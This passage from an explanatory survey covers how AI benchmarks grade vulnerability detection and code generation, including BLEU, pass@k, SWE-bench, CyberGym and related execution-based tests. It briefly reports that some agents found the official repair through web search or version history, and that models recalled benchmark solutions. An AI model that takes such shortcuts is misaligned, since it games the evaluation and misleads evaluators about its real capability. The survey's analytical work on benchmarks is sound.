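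GPT-5.2 still did better than random guessing. A program that flagged functions at random, as often as GPT-5.2 did, would get about 10% of pairs right and reverse another 10%. GPT-5.2 reversed only 1.9%. It gave the two versions different answers in only 13% of pairs, but it was right in about 85% of those.

The share of pairs a model gets right can therefore mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on that measure but reversed six times as many pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend a net score, the share of pairs a model gets right minus the share it reverses. This equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of repaired functions flagged, so it averages zero for a program that ignores the code, whatever its value of p. Claude Opus 4.8 has a net score of 15.8 points and Qwen3-8B has 9.5.

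For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was not clearly different from zero. 64 of the 68 gave the vulnerable and repaired versions the same answer more often than they would have if the two answers were independent. The models were mostly responding to the code the two versions shared, so the repair usually did not change their answer.

Other details of the test mattered less. Cichoń and Dmitruk had other language models judge what each answer concluded, instead of relying on the verdict line. This typically changed the share of pairs a model got right by 0.1 percentage points, but the change was much larger for a few models whose explanations contradicted their verdicts. They also limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens of output instead of 32,768. On 90 pairs, it got 6.7% right with the lower limit and 8.9% with the higher one, a difference that could easily be chance.

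These results apply to models given one function and one prompt. The researchers did not test other prompt wordings, which might change how often a model flags code. The link between F1 and the flag rate would also weaken for a better detector, since a perfect one would flag half the functions and have an F1 of 1.

### What low pair scores show

A low pair score could mean that the model didn't detect the difference between the two versions, or that it did but its verdict doesn't reflect this. To tell which, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) as input.

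Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on six open models and counted how often the vulnerable version in each pair received the higher risk score. The probes ranked about 81% of pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts ranked only 50% to 57% correctly, with identical answers counted as half correct.

Much of that gap could come from length. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always labeling the shorter function as vulnerable would beat the probes. The researchers therefore looked at 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of these correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word counts. But on 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code, the median probe ranked only 55% correctly. The probes seem to have learned to recognize the kind of code that repairs add, such as a new check. They were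 also trained on labeled examples, while the models produced their written verdicts without such training.

Ranking two versions of a function by risk is easier than judging whether a single version is vulnerable. Suppose a probe gives one function a risk score of 0.8 before its repair and 0.7 after, and another function 0.4 before and 0.3 after. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cutoff that flags both vulnerable versions also flags the repaired version of the first function.

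Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in eight code models in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. A single direction in the activations ranked 87% to 88% of C pairs correctly, but the best AUC for separate functions was about 0.65. They caution that the direction may partly reflect code changes in general, not just security repairs.

The advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of flaws. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) tested probes on 147 Python vulnerabilities of types absent from their training data. The probes ranked 61% to 67% of the pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases.

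A probe can also classify single functions, with more modest results. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *Reva*, trained a more complex probe and tested it on PrimeVul's released set of 435 test pairs. Across three language models, its accuracy was 59% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was 7 to 9 points better than asking the same models directly. It classified both functions correctly in 20% to 22% of pairs and both incorrectly in only 2% to 3%. The models' activations therefore contain some information that their direct answers don't reflect, but not enough for a reliable detector.

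The remaining errors may be partly due to the task, which requires judging a function without its surrounding code. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible, and the reviews described earlier found that most vulnerable functions can't be judged without outside context. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, so it is unclear what score would be good.

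The limit is probably well above what single verdicts achieve. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one system that got 64% of the 435 PrimeVul pairs right. It uses several AI agents and first writes out what the code is supposed to do. Extra context does not necessarily help. Lbath and Amini gave their probe information about each function's callers, helpers and file, and removing that information lowered accuracy on validation data by only about one point, which could be chance.

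A detector could earn a high pair score and still raise false alarms on functions that never needed repair. For example, one that flags every unchecked division would get a pair right whenever the repair added the missing check. The pair test contains only functions that someone later repaired, so it would not count false alarms on functions whose callers already rule out a zero divisor. PrimeVul's full test set, with 25,216 functions labeled safe, would count some of them.

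## How do tests judge code that a model writes?

Tests judge code by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. This suits tasks in which a model writes code, because the same function can be written correctly in many ways. A vulnerability detector's answer can be checked against a stored label, but a static benchmark can only check written code by comparing its text with a stored reference solution. It can therefore reject working code that differs from the reference and give broken code a high score for resembling it.

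### Comparing text with a reference solution

The usual measures are exact match and BLEU, which gives partial credit for shared word sequences. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the model's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference, counting each sequence at most as often as it occurs there. Then

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The length penalty is 1 unless the model's code is shorter than the reference. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of tokens in the reference and c is the number in the model's code. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

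Suppose the reference solution finds the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for x in nums:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

One model writes the same code with `<` instead of `>`, so its function returns the smallest number. Another replaces the whole body with `return max(nums)`, which is correct.

| Model's code | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Length penalty | BLEU |
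|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` instead of `>` (wrong) | 26/27 | 24/26 | 22/25 | 20/24 | 1 | 90 |
| `return max(nums)` (right) | 8/11 | 5/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.23 | 12 |

The wrong function scores 90 and the right one scores 12. Most of those 12 points come from the function's first line, which the task would normally supply. Both functions score zero on exact match.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *CodeBLEU* by averaging four measures. The first is ordinary BLEU, and the second is a count of matching single tokens in which keywords such as `return` have five times the usual weight. The other two compare the two programs' grammatical structure and their data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from. In one of the paper's examples, a function returns `x` instead of `y`. Its BLEU is still 95.47 and its structure matches perfectly, but its data flow differs.

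The wrong comparison sign in `largest` changes neither the structure nor the data flow as CodeBLEU defines them. With equal weights, the function's CodeBLEU would be about 97, higher than its BLEU. CodeBLEU also penalizes harmless differences. Ren and colleagues give two sets of figures for a correct program that differs from the reference only in a variable's name. Its BLEU is 68 or 76 out of 100, and its CodeBLEU is higher, at 84 or 88.

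### The evidence that changed the field

*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) introduced TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. The paper evaluated it with exact match, BLEU and a new measure called computational accuracy, which counts a translation as correct if it returns the same output as the reference for every test input.

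| Translation | Exact match | BLEU | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

Exact match missed most of the working translations. Of the functions translated from C++ to Java, 60.9% gave the right outputs, but only 3.1% were identical to the reference.

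The case against BLEU is less clear. Lachaux and colleagues conclude that BLEU does not correlate well with computational accuracy, yet in their table the two measures rank the six translation directions identically. But BLEU does not show how many translations work, since Python to Java scores 64.6 even though three quarters of those translations fail.

BLEU does worse on individual programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and had it write many programs for each problem in a set. Incorrect programs often got higher BLEU scores than correct programs for the same problem, so a researcher could not use BLEU to pick out the ones that worked.

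In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) compared six similarity measures with human judgment. Programmers rated short Python answers from five models on a scale from 0 ("not at all helpful") to 4 ("solves the problem"). Codex and an older model, tranX, had nearly equal BLEU scores, 33.0 and 33.1, but the programmers' ratings, expressed on a scale of 0 to 100, were 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for tranX. CodeBLEU separated these two models, but it could not reliably distinguish three versions of tranX that the programmers rated differently.

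To get more comparisons, the researchers created artificial models by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They concluded that a lead of less than five points on any of the six measures does not reliably show that one model is better on these tasks. Five points may not be enough for BLEU, whose results differed from the programmers' judgments in 12% of the pairs that were five to ten points apart. The programmers rated helpfulness, so a program with a small mistake could still earn a high rating. But a BLEU tie between models that differ by 20 points in helpfulness is a serious problem for a benchmark that ranks models.

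### Similarity scores on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show much the same pattern. *Delulu* (2026) tests models on filling gaps in code. Models with a larger share of answers that pass tests generally also score higher on CodeBLEU and on edit similarity, which is based on the number of characters that differ from the reference answer. But some answers resemble the reference and fail, while others look different and pass. A limit on the number of lines also inflated the edit similarity of the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model.

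Text similarity is much weaker at identifying individual functions that behave alike. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) ran functions written by OLMo-3-32B to see which ones behaved like a given function, then tested whether text measures could find the same matches. With false matches limited to 1%, BLEU found only 15% to 29% of the real matches, depending on the programming language.

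These measures suit bug fixing especially poorly because most of the program should stay the same. *Excision Score* (2025) uses a set of editing tasks in which the model should change about 21% of the text on average, so even an unchanged program would closely resemble the reference. The study compares several similarity measures with test results but omits exact match and edit distance from the main comparison because their correlations were so low.

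Some similarity scores hardly distinguish models. In *FEABench* (2025), where models write code for physics simulation software, text similarity varied less across models than any other measure, partly because every answer contains the same routine code. A single line can also have the same effect as a long block in the reference solution.

Similarity can therefore reveal large differences between models, but it is unreliable for close comparisons and for judging a single program. Researchers still use it when running the code would take a lot of resources. *CARET* (2026), a study of code completion, mainly measures whether the first line of generated code exactly matches the original. *Green AI* (2026) runs tests on small self-contained tasks but uses similarity for completions inside whole projects, because building every project would have limited the size of the study.

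Other benchmarks report both kinds of score. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,800 completion tasks. They ran hidden tests on every answer, measured its similarity to the reference, and had another language model rate it. The best model passed the tests only 43.5% of the time, so tests can still distinguish between current models on short pieces of code.

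### Grading a function with HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that they wrote by hand. Grading takes five steps:

1. The model receives a prompt with the function's name, its arguments and a description of what it should do, often with a few examples.
2. The model writes the body of the function. The evaluation program stops it when it starts something new, such as another function.
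3. The evaluation program puts the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents it from damaging the computer or reaching the network.
4. It runs the problem's unit tests, short checks that call the function and compare the result with the expected one. The model does not see these tests, and there are 7.7 per problem on average.
5. The code passes if it passes every test. Otherwise it fails.

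For `largest`, one test might check that `largest([3, 9, 4])` returns 9. The function with the wrong sign fails because it returns 3, while the version with `max` passes even though it shares little text with the reference. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval when it generated one program per problem, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none.

A pass means only that the code worked on the tested inputs. If a model started with `best = 0` instead of `best = nums[0]`, its function would still return 9 for the list above. It would wrongly return 0 for `[-5, -2]`, but only a test with only negative numbers would reveal this.

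### What pass@k measures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests.

Suppose a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n programs, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failing programs. The chance that a random choice includes at least one passing program is therefore

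pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k of the programs for a problem fail, any choice of k programs must include one that passes, so the result for that problem is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain only failing programs, so the result is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. A simpler calculation uses the observed pass rate of 0.3 and gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. This is too low because it allows the same failing program to be chosen more than once.

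The simpler calculation is also too low on average. Suppose a model's programs pass half the time, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. If researchers generate two programs, the probabilities that none, one or both pass are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The correct formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.75. The simpler calculation gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages 0.625.

Researchers could also generate exactly k programs and check whether any pass, but the result would vary a lot between runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used the formula for values of k up to 100.

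An unreliable model can have a high pass@100. One HumanEval problem had a pass rate of 0.005, or one program in 200, yet its pass@100 would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Someone also still has to find the working program among the 100. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each and 77.5% when any of 100 programs could count. It solved 44.5% when the researchers chose one of the 100 without using the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

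The right value of k depends on how people will use the model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends pass@1 for tools that show a single suggestion, such as code completion. A larger k makes sense if users already have tests they can run to find a working program.

### Grading a bug fix with SWE-bench

HumanEval's functions stand alone, but most bugs occur in large programs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that resolved it.

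The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that developers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They separated the changes to the tests from the other changes, which became the reference solution. They then checked each task by running it:

1. Restore the project to its state before the pull request.
2. Install it with a suitable version of Python and the libraries it needs.
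3. Add the new tests and run them.
4. Apply the reference solution and run the tests again.
5. List the tests that changed from failing to passing, and those that passed both times.

They dropped a task if any step failed or if no test changed from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests seemed to use a function or class that the reference solution had introduced, since a model could not be expected to guess its name. That left the final 2,294 tasks.

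To grade a model, the evaluation program repeats the process with the model's changes in place of the reference solution. The model receives the issue and the restored project, but not the new tests. It solves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing result counts as a failure.

Suppose an issue reports that the earlier `slice_size` function crashes when `num_splits` is zero. A new test calls the function with `num_splits` set to zero and checks that it returns an error code instead of crashing. An older test checks that dividing 12 into three parts gives 4.

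| Model's change | New test | Older test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fails | Passes | Unsolved |
| Return an error for every input | Passes | Fails | Unsolved |
| Return an error if `num_splits` is zero | Passes | Passes | Solved |

Without the older test, a model could stop the crash by disabling the function and still pass. A typical SWE-bench task has one test that must start passing and 51 that must keep passing.

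The grading gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing answer count equally as failures. This rule probably hid few near misses in the original experiments, because in most unsolved tasks where the evaluation program could apply the model's changes, none of the required tests started to pass.

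### Why the setup and the reference solution matter

The same code can pass its tests on one computer and fail on another. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some SWE-bench tests could fail merely because of the operating system or Python version. The original benchmark gave each release of a project its own fixed set of libraries. The current official service runs each task in a container, a package that also holds the system files and an exact copy of the project. Code from different models then runs under the same conditions, and later library updates cannot change the result.

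Running the reference solution first shows whether at least one solution can pass in that environment. If it fails, the fault lies in the setup or the tests, and every model would fail too. Running the tests without any solution identifies tests that already pass, which cannot show that a model fixed the bug. Neither run shows whether the tests would catch a wrong solution or accept a different correct one.

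### What running the code fixes

The clearest gain from tests is that a correct program can pass without resembling the reference. Almost 58% of TransCoder's C++ to Java translations worked but would have failed exact match. Familiar variable names and a project's usual style also don't earn credit by themselves, since they don't make a broken function return the right result.

SWE-bench also supplies the code missing from an isolated function. The model can look up callers, settings and type definitions, but may not find the right ones. The projects average 438,000 lines, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to select files. In almost half of the tasks, a selection of up to 27,000 tokens included none of the files that the reference solution changes. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks with files from the search and 4.8% when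 the researchers gave it those files directly.

Tests also replace labels that researchers infer from a commit. Those labels were often wrong in the vulnerability datasets. A SWE-bench task needs a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, so the builders have seen the program's behavior change.

A model can't score well by always giving the same answer, as a detector could by calling every function "safe". A model that leaves every project unchanged scores zero on SWE-bench, because each task has at least one test that fails without a fix.

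### What running the code leaves unsolved

Tests cannot show how a model arrived at its answer. A memorized fix passes just like one the model worked out. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could recall details of some SWE-bench tasks or their solutions.

The result also depends on the quality of the tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TESTJACK* that 34.4% of the passing solutions they checked broke a requirement of the task. Conversely, overly strict tests can reject correct solutions.

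Ordinary tests are especially weak for concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once. The order of the threads' steps can change from run to run, and a bug may appear only in a rare order. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model checker, a tool that systematically tries the possible orders up to a set limit. It checks for problems such as threads that wait for each other forever. But a program can avoid all of these problems and still compute the wrong result, so its output still needs to be tested.

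The tasks may not be independent or typical either. Django, a web framework, supplies 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, or 37%, so a model that handles Django code well has an advantage. Only about 2.5% of the original pull requests became tasks. The rest included changes without tests and versions that the researchers could not install, so the benchmark provides little evidence about work on poorly tested software.

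Executable tests also require the model's answer to be in a form that the evaluation program can use. In the original SWE-bench experiments, the program could apply Claude 2's changes in only 43% of tasks, and it had to repair the formatting in almost a third of those. Some failures therefore came from badly formatted changes, whether or not the model had understood the bug.

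## Can vulnerability detection be graded by running the program?

Vulnerability detection can be graded by running the program when the flaw makes it fail in a way that a tool can detect. The benchmark requires an input that triggers the flaw, rather than a judgment about whether a function is "vulnerable", and checks that the same input is harmless after the developers' repair. This replaces a label inferred from a commit with an observed failure. However, the method can't show that a program is safe, and it misses flaws that cause no visible error.

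### An input in place of a label

Most of these benchmarks rely on a sanitizer, a compiler feature that adds safety checks to a program. If the running program reads past the end of a buffer, for example, a check stops it and prints a report. Without the sanitizer, the program might keep running with no visible error.

Grading an input takes four steps:

1. Build the version of the program from just before the repair, with the sanitizer switched on.
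2. Build the repaired version in the same way.
3. Run the input on the old version. The sanitizer must report an error.
4. Run the same input on the repaired version. The sanitizer must stay silent.

The second run ties the input to one particular flaw.

| Old version | Repaired version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No error | The input triggers the flaw that the developers repaired |
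| Error | Error | The input triggers another flaw, or the repair is incomplete |
| No error | No error | The input shows nothing |

This approach largely solves the problem of missing context, because the whole program is present. An input can trigger the crash in the earlier `slice_size` function only if some caller passes it zero, so nobody has to judge the function from its text.

Running the program also avoids the wrong labels that come from security fixes, because the grader only compares the program before and after the commit, so no one has to identify which of the changed functions contained the flaw.

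The result still depends on where the input enters. Security testers often test a library with a small program that passes data to it, and if that program is badly written, it could cause a crash that would not happen in any real application.

### ARVO and the problem of old software

Running old software is harder than storing its code as text. A program from 2018 may need libraries that have since changed or download links that no longer work. The image-processing program ImageMagick, for instance, relies on 15 components, and using today's versions of them with old code will probably break the build.

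*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz feeds each program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing, and records those that make it fail. ARVO restores each library to its version at the time and replaces dead links. It keeps a case only if the recorded input crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

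ARVO contains 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 projects, out of 8,921 candidates. In a direct comparison, ARVO's method reproduced 81% of cases, while OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced about 37%.

Rebuilding the programs also exposed errors in the source data. Mei and colleagues found that 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%) were wrong. In more than 300 cases, OSS-Fuzz had marked a flaw as fixed although the recorded input still crashed the newest version. A static dataset built from these records would have contained the same errors.

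ARVO can also search a project's history for the commit that stopped the crash. In one ImageMagick case, OSS-Fuzz had linked the repair to a commit that only edited the change log, and the real fix was among 14 commits. ARVO's search is 89.4% accurate, so some of the fixes it identifies are still wrong. A commit can stop a crash without removing the flaw, for example by changing how the program reads its input.

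Execution doesn't remove duplicates either. ARVO keeps crashes that have different inputs but the same repair. Anyone who trains a model on part of ARVO and tests it on the rest would need to keep crashes with the same repair in the same part, as with the multi-function vulnerabilities described earlier.

### What CyberGym and SEC-bench ask for

ARVO provides cases but does not define a task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined 1,368 of its cases with 139 newer ones to build *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. They removed cases that shared a fix and those whose commit messages contained too little information about the flaw. A language model judged the commit messages, and human reviewers who checked 300 cases found it 96% precise.

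CyberGym tests AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and react to the results. In the main task, called Level 1, an agent receives the old version of the program and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code. The agent can run the program on an input, see what happens and try again. It succeeds if its input passes the before-and-after check.

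*SEC-bench*, by Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), starts from public vulnerability records instead of a fuzzing service. AI agents tried to build each program, reproduce the flaw and prepare a repair. Of 898 candidates, 200 passed all three stages. Reproduction was the main obstacle, with a success rate of 39.4%, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the harder flaws.

SEC-bench has two tasks. In the first, the agent receives the code, a description and the sanitizer's report, and must produce an input that triggers the right type of error in the expected place. In the second, it also receives an input that triggers the error and must repair the program. The repair counts if the program builds and the sanitizer no longer reports the flaw.

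The first published scores were low. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws, and GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a random subset of 300. On SEC-bench, the best agents triggered 18.0% of the flaws and repaired 34.0%.

Using CyberGym's strict check, Wang and colleagues also found 759 inputs that crashed the repaired versions. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, so an agent can find a real flaw and still fail the task if it isn't the flaw being tested. Of the 759 inputs, 35 still crashed the latest versions, revealing nine previously unknown flaws. The researchers also found 18 incomplete repairs and moved those cases to a later version that fixed the problem.

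### From 20% to saturation

CyberGym scores rose quickly. A summary page, also titled *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, in which the security company depthfirst argues for moving to harder tasks, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the benchmark as essentially saturated, meaning its scores can hardly rise further. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The prompt also doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts, and leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of tasks when any flaw counts. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from the task's wording.

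Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses flaws from after CyberGym's collection period and gives the agent no description of them. It has 60 tasks that require a crashing input and 56 that require a repair. In November 2026, a model called Wonder had the top overall score, 80.4%. With only 116 tasks, the standard error is nearly four points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

CyberBench also counts a refusal to work on security tasks as a failure. Two entries for Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% and 74.6%, a gap that refusals might explain. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) goes further and covers finding a vulnerability, producing an input that triggers it, and repairing it, for 920 vulnerabilities.

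### When the setup changes the score

An October 2026 study tested how far such scores depend on the benchmark's setup. For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. They checked every repair in four ways:

1. The program must build.
2. The original crash must not return in ten runs.
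3. The project's existing tests must pass.
4. The tests that the developers added with their own repair must also pass.

In the main experiments, the researchers used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, and changed the information it received. They first compared runs with and without instructions for building and testing the program. They then included those instructions in every run and compared runs with and without the input or short program that triggers the flaw.

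| Cases | Information added | Crash gone | Developers' tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C or C++ | Build and test instructions | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| 62 in Go | Build and test instructions | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| 25 in Rust | Build and test instructions | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| 62 in Go | Readable program that triggers the flaw | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
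| 25 in C or C++ | Crashing input, mostly raw data | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Build instructions helped most in C and C++, where every project has its own build procedure. Go and Rust have standard commands that a model can guess. The 20-point gain is a difference of only five cases, and each setup was run once, so its exact size is uncertain.

How the benchmark presented the flaw also mattered. A short Go program shows which function fails and how to call it. A file of raw data reveals much less, and the C and C++ cases already included a report showing where the crash occurred. Two benchmarks that both "provide a crashing input" may therefore give very different amounts of help.

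Timeouts can also make a working agent fail. In runs with the coding agent Claude Code, Le and colleagues noticed that commands that should have finished within a second took about two minutes. Before each command, the agent tried to contact a second model for a safety check, but their setup blocked the connection. At that rate, 30 commands would waste an hour. They fixed the connection but did not report scores with and without the delay, so its effect on the results is unknown.

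Other faults affected individual cases. Some agents found the official repair through a web search or in the project's version history. One agent wrote a correct repair but failed because it had edited a test file that the grader also needed to change. Such conflicts could affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run.

### Why one vanished crash is weak evidence

A repair can stop a crash without solving the problem behind it. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, whose `range` function lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an empty list. A defensive repair could reject every call that mixes types like this. That would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also break a useful feature, because `range(9.9, '0')` is supposed to treat the text `'0'` as a number. The developers' new test catches this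 mistake by checking that case.

The difference is large even for newer models.

| Model | Crash gone | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's repairs stopped the crash in nearly every benchmark task, but about a third of those repairs failed the developers' tests. The existing tests caught few of these failures, since almost every repair passed them.

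The new tests are a stronger check because they cover inputs similar to the one that caused the crash and specify what the program should do with them. Across 734 results, only one repair passed the developers' tests without fixing the original crash. The tests can still be too narrow, and the study includes only bugs for which developers wrote tests.

SEC-bench's 34.0% repair score is based on whether the crash disappears, so the share of repairs that developers would accept was probably lower. To address this, CyberBench also compares the repaired program with the developers' version on hidden inputs.

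### Isolated functions and whole programs

Agents that can explore and run a whole program now find many real flaws. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) built *CODE-AUGUR*, in which a language model reads a program and writes down the assumptions that make each part seem safe. It adds these to the code as automatic checks, and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them. A violation means either that the program has a flaw or that the model's assumption was wrong.

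Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Code-Augur reproduced 33 of 39 flaws that the organizers of a US government competition had planted in real projects. It had up to four hours and $100 for each challenge, with no description of the flaws. Claude Code, using the same model, found 32. Code-Augur also found 26 flaws beyond those 39, compared with 12 for Claude Code.

Recently disclosed flaws were harder to find. Code-Augur found eight of 24, and Claude Code found ten. But Code-Augur also found 50 other flaws in the same programs, so an agent that scores low on a list of known flaws can still find many others.

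Companies report results on a larger scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes an automated run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

These results look very different from those on isolated functions, where the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through commercial interfaces judged only 6% to 25% of pairs correctly. Wrong labels can't fully explain the low scores, because half of the 1,000 pairs in their pooled test came from flaws that someone had reproduced by running the program. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 177 pairs correctly, so even if all of those were in the reproduced half, it got only 35% of that half right. However, reproducing a flaw doesn't prove that it lies in the function shown, so some of these labels may still be wrong.

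The tasks also differ in ways that make a direct comparison unfair:

| | Isolated pairs | CyberGym, Level 1 | Code-Augur's test on planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | One function at a time | Whole program and a description of the flaw | Whole program |
| What it can do | Read and answer | Run the program and retry | Run the program and retry |
| What counts | Flagging the old version and clearing the repaired one | An input that crashes only the old version | An input that reproduces a known flaw |
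| Do false alarms lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Score | 6% to 25% | 83.1% for Mythos Preview | 85% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Static scores overstated what older classifiers could do, as the drop from BigVul to PrimeVul showed. They may understate what current agents can do, because a function-only test leaves out code and feedback that the agents use. But the agents in these studies also had more time, often used different models, and were not penalized for calling safe code vulnerable. A better comparison would test one model on the same ARVO cases, first as isolated functions and then as programs it can run.

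It is also unclear how much of the progress is in finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence for a similar jump in finding new ones is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

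### What a crash cannot show

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but no number of runs without a crash proves that a program is safe, because each run shows only that one input was harmless. The nine previously unknown flaws in the CyberGym study had been in their programs for an average of at least 969 days, even though OSS-Fuzz tests those projects continuously. When an agent reports nothing, the code may be sound, or the agent may have made a wrong assumption.

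This also makes false alarms hard to count. CyberGym contains only programs with a known flaw, and failed attempts don't reduce an agent's score. Code-Augur's benchmark tests avoid the problem by accepting only findings with a working input. In practice, someone has to read the reports that turn out to be wrong. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. That is a precision of 20%, but precision is bound to fall when few real flaws remain, and curl's maintainers considered the number of false alarms low.

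Some flaws also depend on timing. When Mei and colleagues applied their method to 100 reports of Linux kernel bugs, 20 programs built and ran but did not crash in the time allowed, usually because the bug appears only when several operations happen in a particular order.

The largest gap in grading by execution is flaws in logic or permissions. A program that shows one customer another customer's invoice may not break any memory rule, so a sanitizer would report nothing. CyberGym and SEC-bench therefore cover mainly memory errors in C and C++. Code-Augur found 22 unknown vulnerabilities in widely used projects, including ways around access controls, but Luo and colleagues had to check each one by hand against what the developers intended.

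Benchmark builders can write a separate check for each such flaw. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this for *BountyBench*, which covers 40 flaws in 25 systems, including many types that sanitizers miss. The work is slow, which helps explain why BountyBench is much smaller than CyberGym.

A language model can also write the checks. Korda and Evron (2026) use one in *OpenAnt* to test suspected flaws, such as missing permission checks, in isolated containers. This is faster, but the model that writes the test also sets what counts as proof, so an error in its interpretation could lead it to confirm a flaw that isn't there. OpenAnt also leaves out many flaws that depend on what the program was supposed to do, such as a missing limit on memory use or a departure from a protocol's rules.

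## When do tests give the wrong verdict?

Tests can pass incorrect code when none of them uses an input on which the code fails, which raises a model's score. They can also fail correct code when they check for something that isn't in the task description, which lowers the score.

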